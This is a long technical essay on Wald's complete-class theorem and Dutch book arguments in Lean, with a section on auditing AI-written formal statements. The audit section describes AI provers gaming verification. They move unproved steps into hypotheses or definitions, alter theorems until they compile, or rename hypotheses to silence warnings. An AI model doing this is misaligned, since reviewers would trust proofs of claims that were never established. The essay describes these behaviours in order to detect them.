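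The agent prefers neither X nor Y to Z, but it prefers a coin toss between X and Y to Z because the toss averages 0.5 on both functions. Lederman, in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), finds this kind of preference implausible. His Negative Dominance axiom requires that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. He proves that the axiom is incompatible with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and he would give up independence.

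If the agent can toss the coin itself, the toss becomes one of its options and Z is no longer permitted. More generally, suppose the agent can randomize freely among finitely many plans and a finite set of utility functions represents its preferences. The separation theorem then shows that every unbeaten plan maximizes some weighted average of those functions. Wentworth's claim is therefore provable for each such plan, though the weights may differ from one tree to the next.

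## Complete-class theorems: from undominated rules to priors

The proof that unbeaten plans maximize a weighted average of utility functions also proves Wald's theorem, with states of the world in place of the utility functions and a prior in place of the weights. The version with finitely many states should be the quickest of the three coherence results to formalize in Lean. The main danger is that people use the name "complete-class theorem" for several different claims, one of which is false.

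### The proof for finitely many states

With *k* states, a rule's risk function is a list of *k* numbers, called its risk vector. The risk vectors of all the available rules form the risk set. If the agent can randomize, this set is convex, because choosing a rule with risk vector *x* with probability α and one with risk vector *y* otherwise gives the risk vector α*x* + (1 − α)*y*. The risks are the same whether the agent randomizes before or after seeing the data.

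Let *r* be the risk vector of an admissible rule. The proof that the rule is Bayes has four steps:

1. Let *Q* be the set of vectors that are smaller than *r* in every coordinate. No available rule has its risk vector in *Q*, because it would dominate the admissible one.
2. *Q* and the risk set are convex and disjoint, and *Q* is open. By the separation theorem, there are weights *p*, not all zero, and a number *c* such that *p* · *y* < *c* ≤ *p* · *x* for every *y* in *Q* and every *x* in the risk set.
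3. None of the weights is negative. If *p*₁ were, one could lower *y*₁ without limit while staying in *Q*, and *p* · *y* would eventually exceed *c*.
4. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into a prior. Points of *Q* come as close to *r* as one likes, so *p* · *r* ≤ *c* ≤ *p* · *x* for every *x* in the risk set. The rule therefore has the lowest average risk under this prior.

The first step needs less than admissibility. It needs only that no rule is better in every state at once. The converse is then easy, because a rule that is better in every state has a lower average under any prior. An author could state the exact equivalence like this:

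```lean
theorem bayes_iff {Θ : Type*} [Fintype Θ] (S : Set (Θ → ℝ))
    (hS : Convex ℝ S) (r : Θ → ℝ) (hr : r ∈ S) :
    (∃ p : Θ → ℝ, (∀ θ, 0 ≤ p θ) ∧ ∑ θ, p θ = 1 ∧
        ∀ x ∈ S, ∑ θ, p θ * r θ ≤ ∑ θ, p θ * x θ) ↔
    ¬ ∃ x ∈ S, ∀ θ, x θ < r θ
```

`S` is the risk set, which the theorem doesn't require to be closed or bounded. If there are no states, both sides of the equivalence are false. Mathlib's geometric Hahn–Banach theorem has a version for an open convex set and a disjoint convex set, so the second step is a single application of that theorem.

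### The inspector's four rules

The inspector sees one of two test readings and gives one of two verdicts, so there are four deterministic rules. Let π be the prior probability of a fault.

| Decision rule | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 0 | 1 | π |
| Always reject | 1 | 0 | 1 − π |
| Follow the test | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

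The risk set is the parallelogram with these four corners. The admissible rules lie on its two lower-left edges, one from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.2) and the other from there to (1, 0). The coin toss at (0.5, 0.5) is in the middle of the parallelogram.

At π = 0.2, the bottom of the range in which following the test is best, always passing the part does equally well, and so does any mixture of the two. An inspector who tosses a coin to choose between them has risks of 0.1 and 0.6, and this rule is Bayes only for π = 0.2. Following the test is a corner of the risk set, where many different lines touch the set, so it is Bayes for a range of priors. Someone who sees the inspector follow the test therefore can't tell whether the inspector thinks faults are rare or common.

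One can also find the best rule one reading at a time. If the test reads "faulty", rejecting is at least as good as passing when 0.2(1 − π) ≤ 0.8π, that is, when π ≥ 0.2. If it reads "sound", passing is at least as good as rejecting when 0.2π ≤ 0.8(1 − π), that is, when π ≤ 0.8. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory*, the written plan for a Lean project, has a general formula for the lowest average risk when choosing between two hypotheses. In this example, the formula adds up, over the two readings, the smaller of the two products of prior and likelihood. At π = 0.1 this gives 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1, which is the average risk of always passing.

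### Three claims with one name

People use the theorem's name for any of these claims:

- Every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior.
- The Bayes rules form a complete class.
- Every Bayes rule is admissible.

The proof above establishes that admissible rules are Bayes, for finitely many states and any convex risk set.

The Bayes rules form a complete class only if best rules exist. Duanmu and Roy give an example with one state, in which the agent picks a number *d* greater than 0 and at most 1, and loses *d*. Picking *d*/2 instead always loses less, so no rule is admissible and none is Bayes. "Every admissible rule is Bayes" is then vacuously true, but the empty set of Bayes rules is not a complete class.

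If the risk set is closed and bounded below, every rule that isn't Bayes is dominated by one that is. Let *x* be the risks of a rule that isn't Bayes. Among the points of the risk set that are no worse than *x* in any state, pick a point *y* with the smallest total risk. No point dominates *y*, because it would also be no worse than *x* and would have a smaller total. So *y* belongs to an admissible rule, which is Bayes. Since *x* doesn't belong to a Bayes rule, *y* differs from *x* and therefore dominates it.

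A Bayes rule can be inadmissible. Suppose the inspector has a better test, which never flags a sound part and flags a faulty one 80% of the time. Rejecting only the flagged parts has a risk of 0 when the part is sound and 0.2 when it is faulty. This dominates always passing, which has risks of 0 and 1. But under a prior that gives faults probability 0, both rules have an average risk of 0, the lowest possible, so always passing is a Bayes rule despite being dominated.

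This example also refutes a common shorthand for Wald's theorem, that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some prior. A Bayes rule can be inadmissible, but either of two extra conditions rules this out. The first is that there are finitely many states and the prior gives each one positive weight, because a dominating rule would then have strictly lower average risk. The second is that all Bayes rules for the prior have the same risk function, because any rule that dominated one of them would also be Bayes.

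Rougier requires a positive prior in both directions of the theorem, but the resulting "if and only if" holds only if the risk set has no curved edges. Suppose an agent picks a point in a disc of radius 1 centered at (2, 2), and its loss is the first coordinate in the first state and the second coordinate in the second. The leftmost point, (1, 2), is admissible because every other point has a larger first coordinate. But the disc's tangent there is vertical, so (1, 2) is Bayes only for the prior that puts all its weight on the first state.

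Admissibility of risk vectors needs no new definition in Lean. Lean compares functions pointwise, so `x < r` already means that `x` dominates `r`, and `Minimal (· ∈ S) r` means that `r` is admissible. A reader may misread `x < r` as "smaller in every state", which is the condition in `bayes_iff`.

### Infinitely many states

The standard example is estimating an unknown mean θ, under squared-error loss, from one measurement *x* that is normally distributed around θ with variance 1. Reporting *x* as the estimate has a risk of 1 whatever θ is. Duanmu and Roy note that this rule is admissible but not Bayes.

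Suppose the average of θ² under the prior is a finite number *K*. Reporting *K*/(*K* + 1) times *x* then has an average risk of *K*/(*K* + 1), which is less than 1. If *K* is 99, reporting 0.99*x* has an average risk of 0.99. The advantage is 1/(*K* + 1), which shrinks toward zero as *K* grows but is positive for every such prior.

Statisticians have tried to restore the link in several ways. One is to allow limits of Bayes rules. Reporting *x* is such a limit, because the shrunken report is the best possible under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance *K*, and it approaches *x* as *K* grows. Reporting *x* is also extended Bayes, meaning that for any positive ε, there is a prior under which its average risk is within ε of the lowest possible. Another way is to allow an improper prior, whose total weight is infinite. With uniform weight on the whole line, applying Bayes's formula mechanically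 gives a distribution for θ centered on *x*, and *x* is the best report.

But limits of Bayes rules can be inadmissible. Estimating each unknown mean by its single measurement is a limit of Bayes rules, but Charles Stein proved that another rule dominates it when there are three or more means.

The next table lists the main results, most of them from Duanmu and Roy's survey. A class of rules is essentially complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule in the class is at least as good in every state. A rule is extended admissible if no other rule is better by some fixed positive amount in every state.

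| Main conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Compact sets of states and actions, continuous densities, losses and risks | The Bayes rules form a complete class |
| A compact set of rules, with risk lower semicontinuous in the rule | The extended Bayes rules form an essentially complete class |
| Strictly convex loss that grows without limit, positive densities | Every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules |
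| The same kind of loss, data from an exponential family | Every admissible rule is Bayes for a possibly improper prior |
| Bounded loss, a convex set of rules | Extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for finitely additive priors |
| Continuous risks on a compact set of states | Extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules |

The theorem in the last row is Duanmu and Roy's own. A theorem's statement can easily omit conditions like these even when its proof uses them. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) describes a Lean proof of a lower bound on an estimator's worst-case risk near a given parameter value. The textbook proof opens by adding two assumptions that the theorem doesn't list. The Lean version had to state them as explicit hypotheses, `hl_lsc` and `hTight`.

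Duanmu and Roy avoid most such conditions by letting priors use nonstandard numbers, which include infinitely large numbers and positive infinitesimals. If *K* is infinitely large, shrinking the report gains only 1/(*K* + 1), which is infinitesimal. They prove that a rule with finite risks is extended admissible exactly when it is Bayes for such a prior, up to an infinitesimal difference in average risk.

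*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) gives the corresponding result for admissibility. When the set of rules is convex, a rule is admissible if and only if, among ordinary rules, it is Bayes for some nonstandard prior that gives every ordinary state positive weight. The weight can be infinitesimal but not 0, so the inspector who ignores faults is no longer a counterexample.

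Their proof starts with finitely many rivals. Each rival or mixture of rivals that differs from the admissible rule in risk must do worse in some state. By compactness, finitely many states are enough to catch them all. The finite theorem then gives a positive prior on those states. The nonstandard part combines all these finite problems into a single one. Someone working in Lean could stop before that part, at a theorem that mentions no infinitesimals:

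```lean
theorem prior_against_finitely_many {Θ : Type*} [Nonempty Θ]
    (S : Set (Θ → ℝ)) (hS : Convex ℝ S) (r : Θ → ℝ)
    (hr : Minimal (· ∈ S) r)
    (F : Finset (Θ → ℝ)) (hF : ∀ x ∈ F, x ∈ S) (T : Finset Θ) :
    ∃ (U : Finset Θ) (p : Θ → ℝ), T ⊆ U ∧
      (∀ θ ∈ U, 0 < p θ) ∧ ∑ θ ∈ U, p θ = 1 ∧
      ∀ x ∈ F, ∑ θ ∈ U, p θ * r θ ≤ ∑ θ ∈ U, p θ * x θ
```

`F` is the list of rivals, and `T` is any finite set of states that the prior has to include. Every finite list of rivals has a prior that works, but the prior has to be chosen after `F` because no ordinary prior works against all rivals at once. For example, reporting *x* does better on average than reporting 0.99*x* if θ is equally likely to be 15 or −15. Against 0.999*x* the prior has to be wider, such as 45 or −45 with equal probability.

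### What mathlib contains

As of June 2026, mathlib has much of the vocabulary but not the theorem. Mathlib's *Risk of an estimator* page describes a problem by a space of states `Θ`, a loss `ℓ` and a kernel `P`, which gives the distribution of the data in each state. A decision rule is another kernel, from data to actions, so rules can randomize. The file defines three quantities:

- `avgRisk` is a rule's average risk under a given prior.
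- `bayesRisk` is the greatest lower bound of the average risks of all rules under that prior.
- `minimaxRisk` is the greatest lower bound, over all rules, of a rule's worst risk in any state.

The risk function has no definition of its own, and lemmas write it out as an integral.

Mathlib's *Basic properties of the risk of an estimator* page includes a proof that the Bayes risk for any prior is at most the minimax risk. It also has a data-processing inequality, which implies that adding noise to the data never lowers the Bayes risk. For example, the inspector can't do better on average if a clerk sometimes miscopies the test result. According to a to-do note, the largest Bayes risk equals the minimax risk in many cases. The two are equal for the inspector with the original test, because the Bayes risk is the smallest of π, 1 − π and 0.2, so its maximum is 0.2, and the risk of following the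 test is never higher than 0.2.

Mathlib's *Bayes estimator* page covers the step from a prior to a rule. It defines `IsBayesEstimator` for a rule whose average risk equals the Bayes risk, and proves that choosing the action with the lowest expected loss after each observation gives such a rule, provided the choices form a measurable function. According to a to-do note, mathlib lacks the selection theorems to guarantee this in general. This isn't a problem when there are finitely many observations and actions. Wald's theorem goes from a rule to a prior, so it doesn't need measurable selection.

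Mathlib already has the tool for proving the equality marked as a to-do. Its page *Formalization of Sion's version of the von Neumann minimax theorem* covers a function *f*(*x*, *y*) on two convex sets, the first of them compact. Roughly, *f* must be convex and lower semicontinuous in *x*, and concave and upper semicontinuous in *y*, though weaker forms of convexity and concavity are enough. Minimizing over *x* and maximizing over *y* then gives the same value in either order.

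In *Sion's Minimax*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat, Meiburg (2025) announced a Lean proof of Sion's minimax theorem and then learned that Antoine Chambert-Loir and Anatole Dedecker had already finished one in a separate repository. Meiburg had searched for an existing proof a few months earlier and missed it.

The to-do equality would also give a second proof of Wald's theorem for finitely many states and bounded losses. Take a rule with risks *r*, none above *C*, that no other rule beats in every state. Add *C* − *r*(θ) to every loss in state θ. The rule now has risk *C* in every state, and every other rule has risk at least *C* in some state, so the minimax risk is *C*. By the equality, the supremum of the Bayes risks over all priors is also *C*. With finitely many states the set of priors is compact, so some prior attains this supremum, and the original rule is Bayes for that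 prior.

For example, if the starting rule is always passing, which has risks of 0 and 1, and *C* is 1, then every loss on a sound part rises by 1 and losses on a faulty part stay the same. Always passing now has a risk of 1 on both kinds of part. Following the test has risks of 1.2 and 0.2, which average 1.2 − π. That average is at least 1 exactly when π is at most 0.2, the range of priors for which always passing is a Bayes rule.

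### Infinite losses and empty priors

Losses in mathlib take values in the extended nonnegative reals, `ℝ≥0∞`, which include infinity. This makes integrals easy to define, but the separation theorem needs a real vector space, where one can subtract.

Infinite losses also make Wald's theorem false, even with two states. If the agent in the disc example can also take an action with loss 0 in the first state and infinite loss in the second, the point (1, 2) is still admissible, because any chance of taking the new action makes the risk in the second state infinite. Before the action was added, (1, 2) was Bayes only for the prior that gives the second state weight 0. In Lean, 0 times infinity is 0, so under this prior the new action has an average risk of 0, while the point has an average risk of 1. The point is therefore no longer Bayes for any prior.

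The simplest fix is to assume that every rule has finite risks, as Duanmu and Roy do, and then convert the risks to real numbers. The assumption has to come first because Lean's conversion function, `ENNReal.toReal`, turns infinity into 0. Without the assumption, the new action would appear to have zero risk in both states and would dominate everything.

Sion's theorem is more flexible, since one of mathlib's versions allows values in any complete, densely ordered linear order, including `ℝ≥0∞`. But the two convex sets must still be in real vector spaces, and mathlib's measures and kernels don't form real vector spaces because they can't be negative. If there are finitely many states, an author can represent priors as lists of weights instead.

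The existing definitions also allow priors and rules that no statistician would count as such. `IsBayesEstimator` accepts any measure as the prior, including the zero measure, under which every rule has average risk 0 and is therefore Bayes. A theorem that each admissible rule is Bayes for some measure would thus be trivial. Requiring the prior to be a probability measure fixes this.

Improper priors cause the opposite problem. In the measurement example, every rule has infinite average risk under the uniform weight on the line, so every rule attains the Bayes risk, even the one that always reports 7. Even a probability measure can make every rule's average risk infinite if the loss is unbounded, so a statement should also require the rule's own average risk to be finite.

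Rules need a similar restriction. A kernel in mathlib doesn't have to give total probability 1, and the kernel that is 0 everywhere has risk 0 in every state because it never takes an action. If a definition of domination allowed this kernel, it would dominate every rule with a positive risk in some state. The definition should compare only Markov kernels, which have total probability 1.

An author who wants Wald's theorem in mathlib's own terms therefore has to supply the following:

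| Missing piece | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Domination and admissibility | Definitions for Markov kernels, using the integral that mathlib calls the risk |
| Convexity of the risk set | A proof that a mixture of two rules is a rule, with the corresponding mixture of risks |
| Existence of a prior | `bayes_iff`, then a conversion from weights to a probability measure |
| Complete class | A proof that the risk set is closed, which is easiest with finitely many readings and actions |
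| Admissibility of Bayes rules | A prior that gives every state positive weight, or uniqueness |

None of this looks difficult for finitely many states. The version with a compact set of states would take much longer, because the author would also have to choose topologies and prove that the risks are continuous.

### One plan, fixed in advance

Wald's theorem assumes a loss, a data model, and an agent that cares only about its expected loss over the possible data in each state. An inspector who wanted to avoid the worst outcome in each state, however unlikely, would rank the rules differently. The theorem therefore justifies averaging over states only for an agent that already averages its loss over the data within each state.

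The prior it provides need not be the agent's credence either, because only the product of prior and loss affects the ranking. Suppose one inspector gives a fault a probability of 1/11 and considers missing a fault ten times as bad as scrapping a sound part. Another gives a fault a probability of 1/2 and considers both errors equally bad. They rank all the rules the same way, so nobody could tell them apart from the rules they choose.

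Wald's theorem is about complete plans, each of which specifies what the agent will do after every possible observation. This is true even in the sequential problems Wald studied, where a statistician decides after each observation whether to stop or take another. The plans are still compared before the first observation.

An agent that compares its options only after the reading arrives may choose a dominated plan without ever choosing a dominated option. Passing a part gives a loss of 1 if it is faulty, and rejecting it gives a loss of 1 if it is sound, so neither option dominates the other, whether the original test reads "faulty" or "sound". An inspector who has no prior and avoids only dominated options may therefore pass every part that tests "faulty" and reject every part that tests "sound". This is the rule with risks of 0.8 and 0.8, which is worse in both states than following the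 test.

Each of those choices is permissible on its own, like the two swaps that leave an agent with the plain egg. An inspector could avoid the loss by adopting a plan at the start and carrying it out resolutely, or by holding a prior strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 and minimizing expected loss after each reading. Wald's theorem gives no reason to prefer either remedy, because its definition of a rule already assumes that the agent will follow the plan.

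## Auditing a formal statement

The definition of a decision rule can contain an assumption about sticking to plans, and few people would look for it there. AI systems can now write long Lean proofs, so finding assumptions like this is often the hardest part left for a person.

The kernel can't audit a formal statement. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time under a smooth external force. Bastounis and colleagues soon argued that the Lean theorem establishes less than the accompanying paper, as Coretto recounts in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026). The kernel had already accepted the proof, so the dispute was about what the formal statement meant. A month later, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According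 to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and in many cases, including this collection, nobody had yet run them systematically.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often AI systems state the wrong theorem. An AI agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean without proving them. It could search mathlib and see Lean's error messages. 87.2% of the translations compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections, so at least 23.8% of the translations compiled but did not state the original theorem.

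Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled about 95% of the time. One judge rejected 54 of these, and a follow-up review found real errors in only four of the 54. But nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the agent's prompt prohibited inventing definitions. A coherence theorem usually needs new definitions of an agent, an acceptable bet and a loss, which creates more opportunities for error.

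### A Dutch book theorem with a fault

Suppose an AI system produces this, where `g w` is the agent's gain from a gamble in case `w`:

```lean
structure Agent (W : Type*) [Fintype W] where
  p : W → ℝ
  nonneg : ∀ w, 0 ≤ p w
  total : ∑ w, p w = 1

def Agent.Accepts {W : Type*} [Fintype W]
    (a : Agent W) (g : W → ℝ) : Prop :=
  0 ≤ ∑ w, a.p w * g w

theorem coherence {W : Type*} [Fintype W] (a : Agent W)
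    (safe : ∀ g, a.Accepts g → ∃ w, 0 ≤ g w) :
    ∃ p : W → ℝ, (∀ w, 0 ≤ p w) ∧ ∑ w, p w = 1 ∧
      ∀ g, a.Accepts g ↔ 0 ≤ ∑ w, p w * g w :=
  ⟨a.p, a.nonneg, a.total, fun _ => Iff.rfl⟩
```

The proof type-checks in Lean. Someone skimming the code would take it for a proof of the Dutch book theorem, which is that an agent's choices follow some probability if the agent accepts no gamble that loses in every case.

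### Read every definition

An auditor looks up the definition of each name in the theorem, then of each name in those definitions, until only familiar library terms remain. Here, an agent accepts a gamble if the expected gain under `p` isn't negative, and `nonneg` and `total` make `p` a probability. Every `Agent` therefore has coherent credences by definition, although a Dutch book argument is supposed to establish that.

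Library definitions need checking too. One textbook statement that Zhang and colleagues used is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's translation is false because mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis but does not contain the identity.

Division by 0 can also cause trouble in a theorem about updating. In Lean, any number divided by 0 is 0. Suppose a paper defines the new credence in H, after learning E, as P(H and E) divided by P(E). If an agent gave E credence 0 and then learns E, its new credence in everything is 0, including tautologies. A bookmaker can exploit that agent even though it followed the definition.

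### List the hypotheses against the source

The next step is to list every assumption, including structure fields and conditions in square brackets, next to the source passage that supports it. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* explains why this matters for AI-written proofs. An AI agent that can't prove a step may add it to the theorem as a hypothesis, which the paper calls "hypothesis laundering", or build it into a definition ("definition drift"), and the code will still compile without `sorry`.

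In that project, a separate AI agent pairs each assumption with a quotation and page number from the textbook. It then puts the assumption in one of four classes: stated in the source, implied by it, needed only to express the idea in Lean, or unsupported. For `coherence`, with de Finetti's definition as the source, the list could look like this:

| Part of the Lean statement | De Finetti's definition | Class |
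|---|---|---|
| `safe` | No choice of stakes makes a Dutch book | Stated |
| `Fintype W` | Finitely many priced events have finitely many truth vectors | Implied |
| Gambles as functions `W → ℝ` | A bet has a definite gain in each case | Needed for Lean |
| `Accepts` covers every gamble | The individual has priced only certain events | Unsupported |
| `p`, `nonneg` and `total` | The prices need not come from a probability | Unsupported |

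The last two rows are both definition drift.

An extra hypothesis can also reveal a fault in the source. Coretto formalized five classical results in statistics and traced 32 conditions to their sources. The sources state 22 of these and tacitly assume nine. The remaining condition exposed a gap in a standard proof, which applies a law of large numbers at a random point although the law covers only fixed points. *PaperFormalizer* reports a test on one of its authors' own papers, in which five of the seven results proved false as printed. The system also had to make 94 readings explicit, and sent the authors questions about points that the text left open. Nobody can ask de Finetti such questions, so an audit of a Dutch book theorem should record which reading the formalizer chose and from which text.

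### Show that the hypotheses can hold together

A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is true but applies to nothing. `coherence` passes this check because every `Agent` satisfies `safe`: a gamble that loses in every case has a negative expected gain. The following money-pump theorem doesn't pass:

```lean
def KeepsOffering : DTree O → Prop
  | .stop _ => False
  | .offer a d => KeepsOffering a ∧ KeepsOffering d

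theorem relentless_pump (P : O → O → Prop) [DecidableRel P]
    (sour : O → O) (t : DTree O) (h : KeepsOffering t) :
    Pumped P sour t
```

`KeepsOffering` is meant to describe an exploiter who always has another offer. But every `DTree` is finite and ends in a `stop`, so no tree has this property. The theorem is therefore easy to prove for any preferences, including sensible ones.

Coelho reports a case from formal-mathfin, the Lean library of mathematical finance. The library had theorems on how option prices in a model with *n* time steps approach the Black–Scholes formula as *n* grows. They assumed that the model allows no arbitrage for every *n*. This assumption fails when *n* is 0, so the theorems applied to no market, although an earlier version of Coelho's paper had described them as checked from end to end. The automatic checks did not detect the problem, and it was found only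 when someone read the statement. The corrected theorem requires at least one step, and the library now includes a proof that the assumption holds whenever the interest rate is small enough relative to the volatility.

The best evidence that a theorem's hypotheses are compatible is a second theorem giving an example that satisfies them all. The example should be of the kind the argument is about. The continuity axiom printed with the Lean version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can be satisfied, but only by an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries.

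### Test the definitions on known cases

The auditor then tries the definitions on one case that should pass and one that should fail. An agent with prices of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain should be safe, and an `Agent` with those numbers as `p` behaves correctly. An agent with prices of 0.6 for both should be exploitable. It would buy either bet, so it would have to accept two gambles, and Lean can prove that no `Agent` accepts both:

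```lean
example : ¬ ∃ a : Agent (Fin 2),
    a.Accepts ![0.4, -0.6] ∧ a.Accepts ![-0.6, 0.4]
```

The two expected gains add up to −0.2, so at least one of them is negative. `coherence` therefore leaves out exactly the agents that the Dutch book argument is used to criticize.

An agent that prices a possible event at 0 is a useful borderline test. It can be coherent but not strictly coherent, so the result shows which notion the author formalized. For a money pump, the professor's cycle should lead to a payment in the three-offer tree, but ordinary transitive preferences should not. If the tests stay in the file as `example`s, a later change that breaks a definition will stop the file from compiling.

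### Check the axioms

Running `#print axioms coherence` lists only Lean's three standard axioms, so the faulty theorem passes again. The command catches a different kind of fault. Suppose an author declares the separation theorem as an axiom but forgets to require convexity. The author has then assumed that for any set *K* of vectors and any *q* outside it, some stakes *s* make *s* · (*v* − *q*) negative for every *v* in *K*.

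Let *K* contain the two truth values of a single proposition, 0 and 1, and let the price be 0.5. The agent's gains are −0.5*s* and 0.5*s*. The axiom says both are negative, which is impossible, so Lean can prove anything from it. If the author stated the same claim as a hypothesis instead, it would not appear in the list of axioms, but the theorem would be vacuous. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* also has "bridge hypotheses" that appear in its theorem statements but not among its axioms.

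Projects can automate this check. The build of formal-mathfin fails if any of 1,111 definitions and theorems starts to depend on an extra axiom. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a similar test for all 56 declarations in its development. According to Coretto, StatLean contains 44 axioms, most of them standard results stated without proof. Anyone who builds a complete-class theorem on StatLean should check which of them the proof uses.

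### Look for the conclusion among the hypotheses

The last check is whether the hypotheses already contain the conclusion. The proof of `coherence` just returns the fields of `Agent`. By default, Lean warns that the proof never uses `safe`, the only hypothesis about avoiding loss. An AI system could silence this warning by renaming the hypothesis `_safe`, so deleting the hypothesis and seeing whether the proof still works is a more reliable test.

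A hypothesis can be equivalent to the conclusion without the statement being flawed. The two sides of `dutch_book` are equivalent, but proving one from the other requires the separation theorem, whereas proving `coherence` requires no mathematics.

Coelho gives every result in formal-mathfin a label that shows how much of it the library proves:

| Label | Results | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 766 | The library proves the result it names |
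| Library wrapper | 18 | The entry restates a theorem from another library |
| Reduced core | 20 | The entry proves less than its name suggests |

In 11 of the reduced cores, a structure has the textbook conclusion as a field, so the proof only reads it off. Three more assume a step that the library hasn't proved, and six prove special cases or limited facts about formulas from the literature. The project's page, *formal-mathfin*, gives 19 reduced cores in its opening and 20 in its list of limitations. The correct number is 20, because only 20 brings the total to 804.

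Whether a theorem is a full result or a reduced core depends on the claim it is used to support. `upfront_pump` is a full result about what a sophisticated agent with cyclic preferences does in one decision tree. It would be a reduced core if used as a proof that cyclic preferences are irrational, because the theorem doesn't include the principles that connect paying with irrationality.

### Separate the statement from the proof

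Auditing is easier if the statement and its definitions have a short file of their own. Lean's comparator tool uses such a file, called the challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The complete proof goes in a separate solution file. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator guarantees that the two files state the same theorem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the kernel is correct and that the solution can't escape from its sandbox.

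The assumption about the kernel matters because Lean has had a soundness bug, as Xena mentions. For one theorem in formal-mathfin, comparator therefore runs six kernels. The challenge file for that theorem also includes an example that satisfies the hypotheses. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, one participant recommends writing a challenge file even after finishing the proof, because it gives people a version of the statement that is easy to inspect.

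The challenge file for `dutch_book` would need only the five-line statement, which uses no new definitions. The file for `upfront_pump` would need its own statement and the definitions of trees, foresight and being pumped. Comparator would also accept `coherence` if the challenge file contained the same faulty definition of `Agent`.

### Ask another model

An AI reviewer can catch some faults before a person reads the statement. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes a blind test in which a translator sees only the Lean code and translates it into ordinary language. A judge then checks whether the translation and the textbook statement imply each other. A blind translation of `coherence` might be "if an agent accepts gambles according to a probability, there is a probability according to which it accepts gambles". This doesn't imply the Dutch book theorem, so `coherence` should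 get the lowest score.

Lean Pool has also used AI reviewers. Ilin reports that they found formal statements that didn't match the advertised results, along with incomplete results and duplicate definitions. Nobody independently checked the reviewers' accuracy, so it is unclear how many mismatches they missed. The median cost per review was $0.20 for 285 early reviews and the equivalent of $89 for six later ones. Lean Pool has since redesigned and paused the service.

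Zhang and colleagues counted a translation as faithful only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10. To test these judges, they had three people review translations by another system. Among the 53 translations that compiled, the human majority agreed with 44 of the judges' 46 acceptances but only four of their seven rejections.

A judge's rejections are less likely to be correct as the translator improves. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if 1% are unfaithful, 8% of its rejections are correct. With a good translator, a rejection is mainly a reason to reread the statement.

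Another warning sign is a translation that took many steps to compile. When the agent could see Lean's error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably need more steps, but an agent can also remove an error by changing the theorem.

A person still has to read the result. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* collects AI-written formalizations that the kernel accepts without `sorry`, but labels their faithfulness as experimental and needing human verification. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes the proofs.

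### What checking settled about Birnbaum's theorem

Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that the sufficiency and conditionality principles, which many statisticians accept, together imply the likelihood principle, which many reject. Under the sufficiency principle, discarding data that carry no information about an unknown quantity leaves the evidence unchanged. Under the conditionality principle, if a coin toss unrelated to that quantity decides which experiment to run, only the experiment actually run matters. Under the likelihood principle, two results are equivalent evidence if their probabilities, as functions of the unknown quantity, are proportional.

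Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, verified in Lean that the first two principles are together equivalent to the third, provided the outcomes and the possible values of the unknown quantity are both finite in number. To state conditionality, they had to specify how the outcomes of one experiment correspond to those of another. Michael Evans had left this implicit in the 2013 treatment they build on. They also verified counterparts of all ten of Evans's numbered results.

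Under Lincovil Curivil and Patriota's definition, conditionality isn't transitive. It can link one result to a second, and the second to a third, without directly linking the first to the third. Birnbaum's argument needs chains of such links. If a single function gives every result an evidential value, and directly linked results have equal values, then so do the results at the two ends of a chain. This is why they focus on whether a single function should represent conditionality.

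Lean can't settle that question, but it has removed doubt about the derivation, so a critic of the likelihood principle has to reject one of the definitions or the use of a single function. Likewise, defenders of resolute choice can accept the proof of `upfront_pump` and reject `foresee`.

### Counting the assumptions in Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on. The economist Scott Kominers and the company Axiom Math formalized the theorem in *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*, which has "assumption accounting" in its subtitle. The repository, Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, has separate folders for the input to the company's AI prover, the prover's output and the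 final version cleaned up by hand, so an auditor can see what changed.

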